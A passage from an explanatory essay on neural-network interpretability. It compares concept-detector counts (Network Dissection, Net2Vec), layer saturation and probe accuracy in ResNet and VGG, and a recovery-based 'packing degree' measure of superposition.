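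In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched single channels with concepts. They assembled a dataset, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each channel, they marked the image regions with its strongest 0.5 percent of activations and compared them with the regions labelled for each concept. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the two regions' overlap exceeded 4 percent of their combined area. They then counted the concepts that had at least one detector in the layer.

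Bau and colleagues warn that a channel scores poorly if it matches a concept that is absent from Broden. Human raters judged labels for channels that people had found interpretable in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the fifth convolutional layer, they accepted 71 percent of the method's labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent respectively. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for the method's first-layer labels to Broden's limited range of simple colours and textures.

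The count of distinct detectors has the same upper limit as effective rank, because each channel is assigned only its best-matching concept. A layer with 256 channels can't have more than 256 distinct detectors, even if it represents more features.

The number of distinct detectors also depends on whether features line up with channels. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, that number fell by 80 percent. The rotation would not have changed the effective rank, and a linear probe on all the channels could have compensated with different weights.

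In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same dataset but learned a weight for every channel. Combinations of channels detected concepts better on average than the best single channel did, and up to four times better for some colours. When they restricted the number of channels used to locate a concept in AlexNet's fifth layer, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. They also found that one channel often helps encode several concepts.

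They argue that a network has to use combinations because it usually has far fewer channels than concepts to represent. Their version of Broden has 1,189 concepts, more than four times the number of channels in that layer. But this doesn't establish superposition, even if probes could detect every concept, because the layer may still have no more features than channels. The labels overlap heavily, since one patch of an image can be "cat", "leg" and "black" at once, and a probe for "bedroom" could rely on a feature for beds.

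*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares both approaches with local concept vectors, instead of assuming that one global vector is enough for each concept. If a concept needs several quite different vectors, it is unclear whether to count it as one feature or several.

### Saturation and probe accuracy in ResNet-18

Richter and colleagues compared an effective rank with probes on the same convolutional layers, although their probes measured progress on a task rather than a number of concepts. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images at their original size of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged to 224 by 224 and 1,024 by 1,024. Enlarging the images adds no detail, so it mainly changes how large an object is relative to the filters.

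For every convolutional layer, the researchers computed layer saturation and trained a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier that estimates the probability of each class. The probes had the same ten-class task as the network, so their accuracy indicates how much of the classification a linear classifier can already do at each layer.

| Image size | Layers with higher saturation | Layers where probe accuracy improves | Network's test accuracy |
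|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | Early | Early | 84.61% |
| 224 × 224 | Spread through the network | Spread through the network | 92.55% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Late | Late | 86.77% |

At 32 by 32 pixels, the later layers had low saturation and did not improve the probes' accuracy. Richter and colleagues call a run of such layers a tail, defined as at least three consecutive layers whose average saturation is at least 50 percent below the average for the rest of the network. They take a tail as a sign that its layers contribute little to the classification, though they concede that the definition misses some patterns they would recognise by eye.

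Two further experiments support this interpretation. One replaced the first two layers of ResNet-18, which shrink the image, with a single convolution that keeps its size. The tail disappeared, and accuracy on the small images rose from 83.46 to 94.51 percent. The other removed the tail layers of VGG19 and retrained the rest. This cut the number of parameters from about 20.2 million to 2.4 million, and accuracy rose from 86.63 to 89.35 percent.

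In plain stacks of layers such as VGG, tails tend to start where each output value depends on an area larger than the whole image, so later layers cannot add wider context. This rule works less well for networks with shortcuts, because information can reach a layer by several routes.

Layers in a tail can still hold the class information. In VGG16, the probes kept roughly the same accuracy throughout the tail, although saturation was much lower there. The network had already solved the task as well as it would, and representing the answer took few dimensions. In a ResNet-34, probe accuracy rose and fell within the tail, which Richter and colleagues attribute to information bypassing some layers through shortcuts. A probe on a bypassed layer can therefore fail even though the network still has the information elsewhere.

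Richter and colleagues also found a tail in ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at the original size. So part of the fall in Stringer's counts may be real, even though his code and small sample would produce one anyway.

The comparison supports using saturation to find layers that a network could do without, at least on small datasets. The ImageNet experiments measured only saturation, because training the probes would have taken too many resources. The comparison provides much less evidence about how many features a layer represents, because all the probes had to distinguish the same ten classes.

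The two measurements also use different inputs. Saturation treats each position as a sample, while the probes received a 4 by 4 grid of averages for every channel. A probe could therefore use some of the spatial arrangement that the spectrum of the channel matrix does not capture.

### Counting recoverable features

Shi and colleagues' recovery-based definition of superposition comes closer to what a feature count should measure. From it they derive the packing degree, the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to within a stated tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions, but a layer with superposition can also have a value below 1. The earlier example, a layer with 20 features in 5 of its 100 dimensions, would have a packing degree of 0.2 if a decoder could recover all 20.

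The packing degree depends on the decoder and the tolerance. The table shows this for the pentagon, with independent features that are either 0 or 1. The tolerance is 10 percent, so a decoder must recover at least 90 percent of each feature's variance.

| Decoder | Variance recovered, features present in 10% of inputs | Packing degree | Variance recovered, features present in 1% of inputs | Packing degree |
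|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Weighted sum with a threshold | About 80% | 0 | About 98% | 2.5 |
| Any function | Over 99.9% | 2.5 | Over 99.9% | 2.5 |

The effective rank is 2 throughout. If the tolerance were 25 percent, the decoder with a threshold would qualify in both cases, and its packing degree for the more common features would rise from 0 to 2.5.

An unrestricted decoder does so well because every combination of features gives a different point in the plane, except that all five together cancel out and look the same as none. This works only if each feature is exactly 0 or 1. If strengths can vary, features 1 and 3 together can produce the same activation vector as a weaker feature 2, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

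A later layer of the network might not be able to do such a complicated calculation. The best decoder for studying a network is arguably one that resembles the network's own layers, such as a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. The researcher still has to choose the decoder, and that choice affects the answer.

The choice of feature list also matters, even with no noise and perfect decoding. Suppose again that exactly one of the pentagon's features is present at a time. Three different lists can then describe the same five activation vectors.

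| Feature list | Do directions overlap? | Packing degree |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | No | 0 |
| The five original features | Yes | 2.5 |
| The five features and the five neighbouring pairs ("1 or 2", and so on) | Yes | 5 |

The third list meets the definition because we can write each activation vector as a weighted sum of ten directions. We halve the length of the five original directions and add a new direction for each pair. Each new direction points halfway between the pair's two features and has a length of 0.31. When feature 1 is present, the pairs "1 or 2" and "5 or 1" are also present, and their two directions add up to the missing half of feature 1's direction. A decoder can recover all ten values because each of the five activation vectors corresponds to one known set of values.

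The activations alone therefore can't determine whether this layer has superposition, or how much. The five original features give the sparsest description, with one active feature per input compared with three for the longer list, but choosing them for that reason assumes that the network's features are sparse. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish recovering a feature's value from identifying its direction, and identifying the direction requires further assumptions about how the features produce the activations. In a trained network, the researcher has to propose which properties of the input are features before estimating their directions.

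Probes can provide part of the evidence that a layer uses superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a study of language models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in which neurons in early layers responded to particular compound words and also to unrelated word sequences. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other combinations tested. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. The neurons might instead have been responding to combinations of simpler features.
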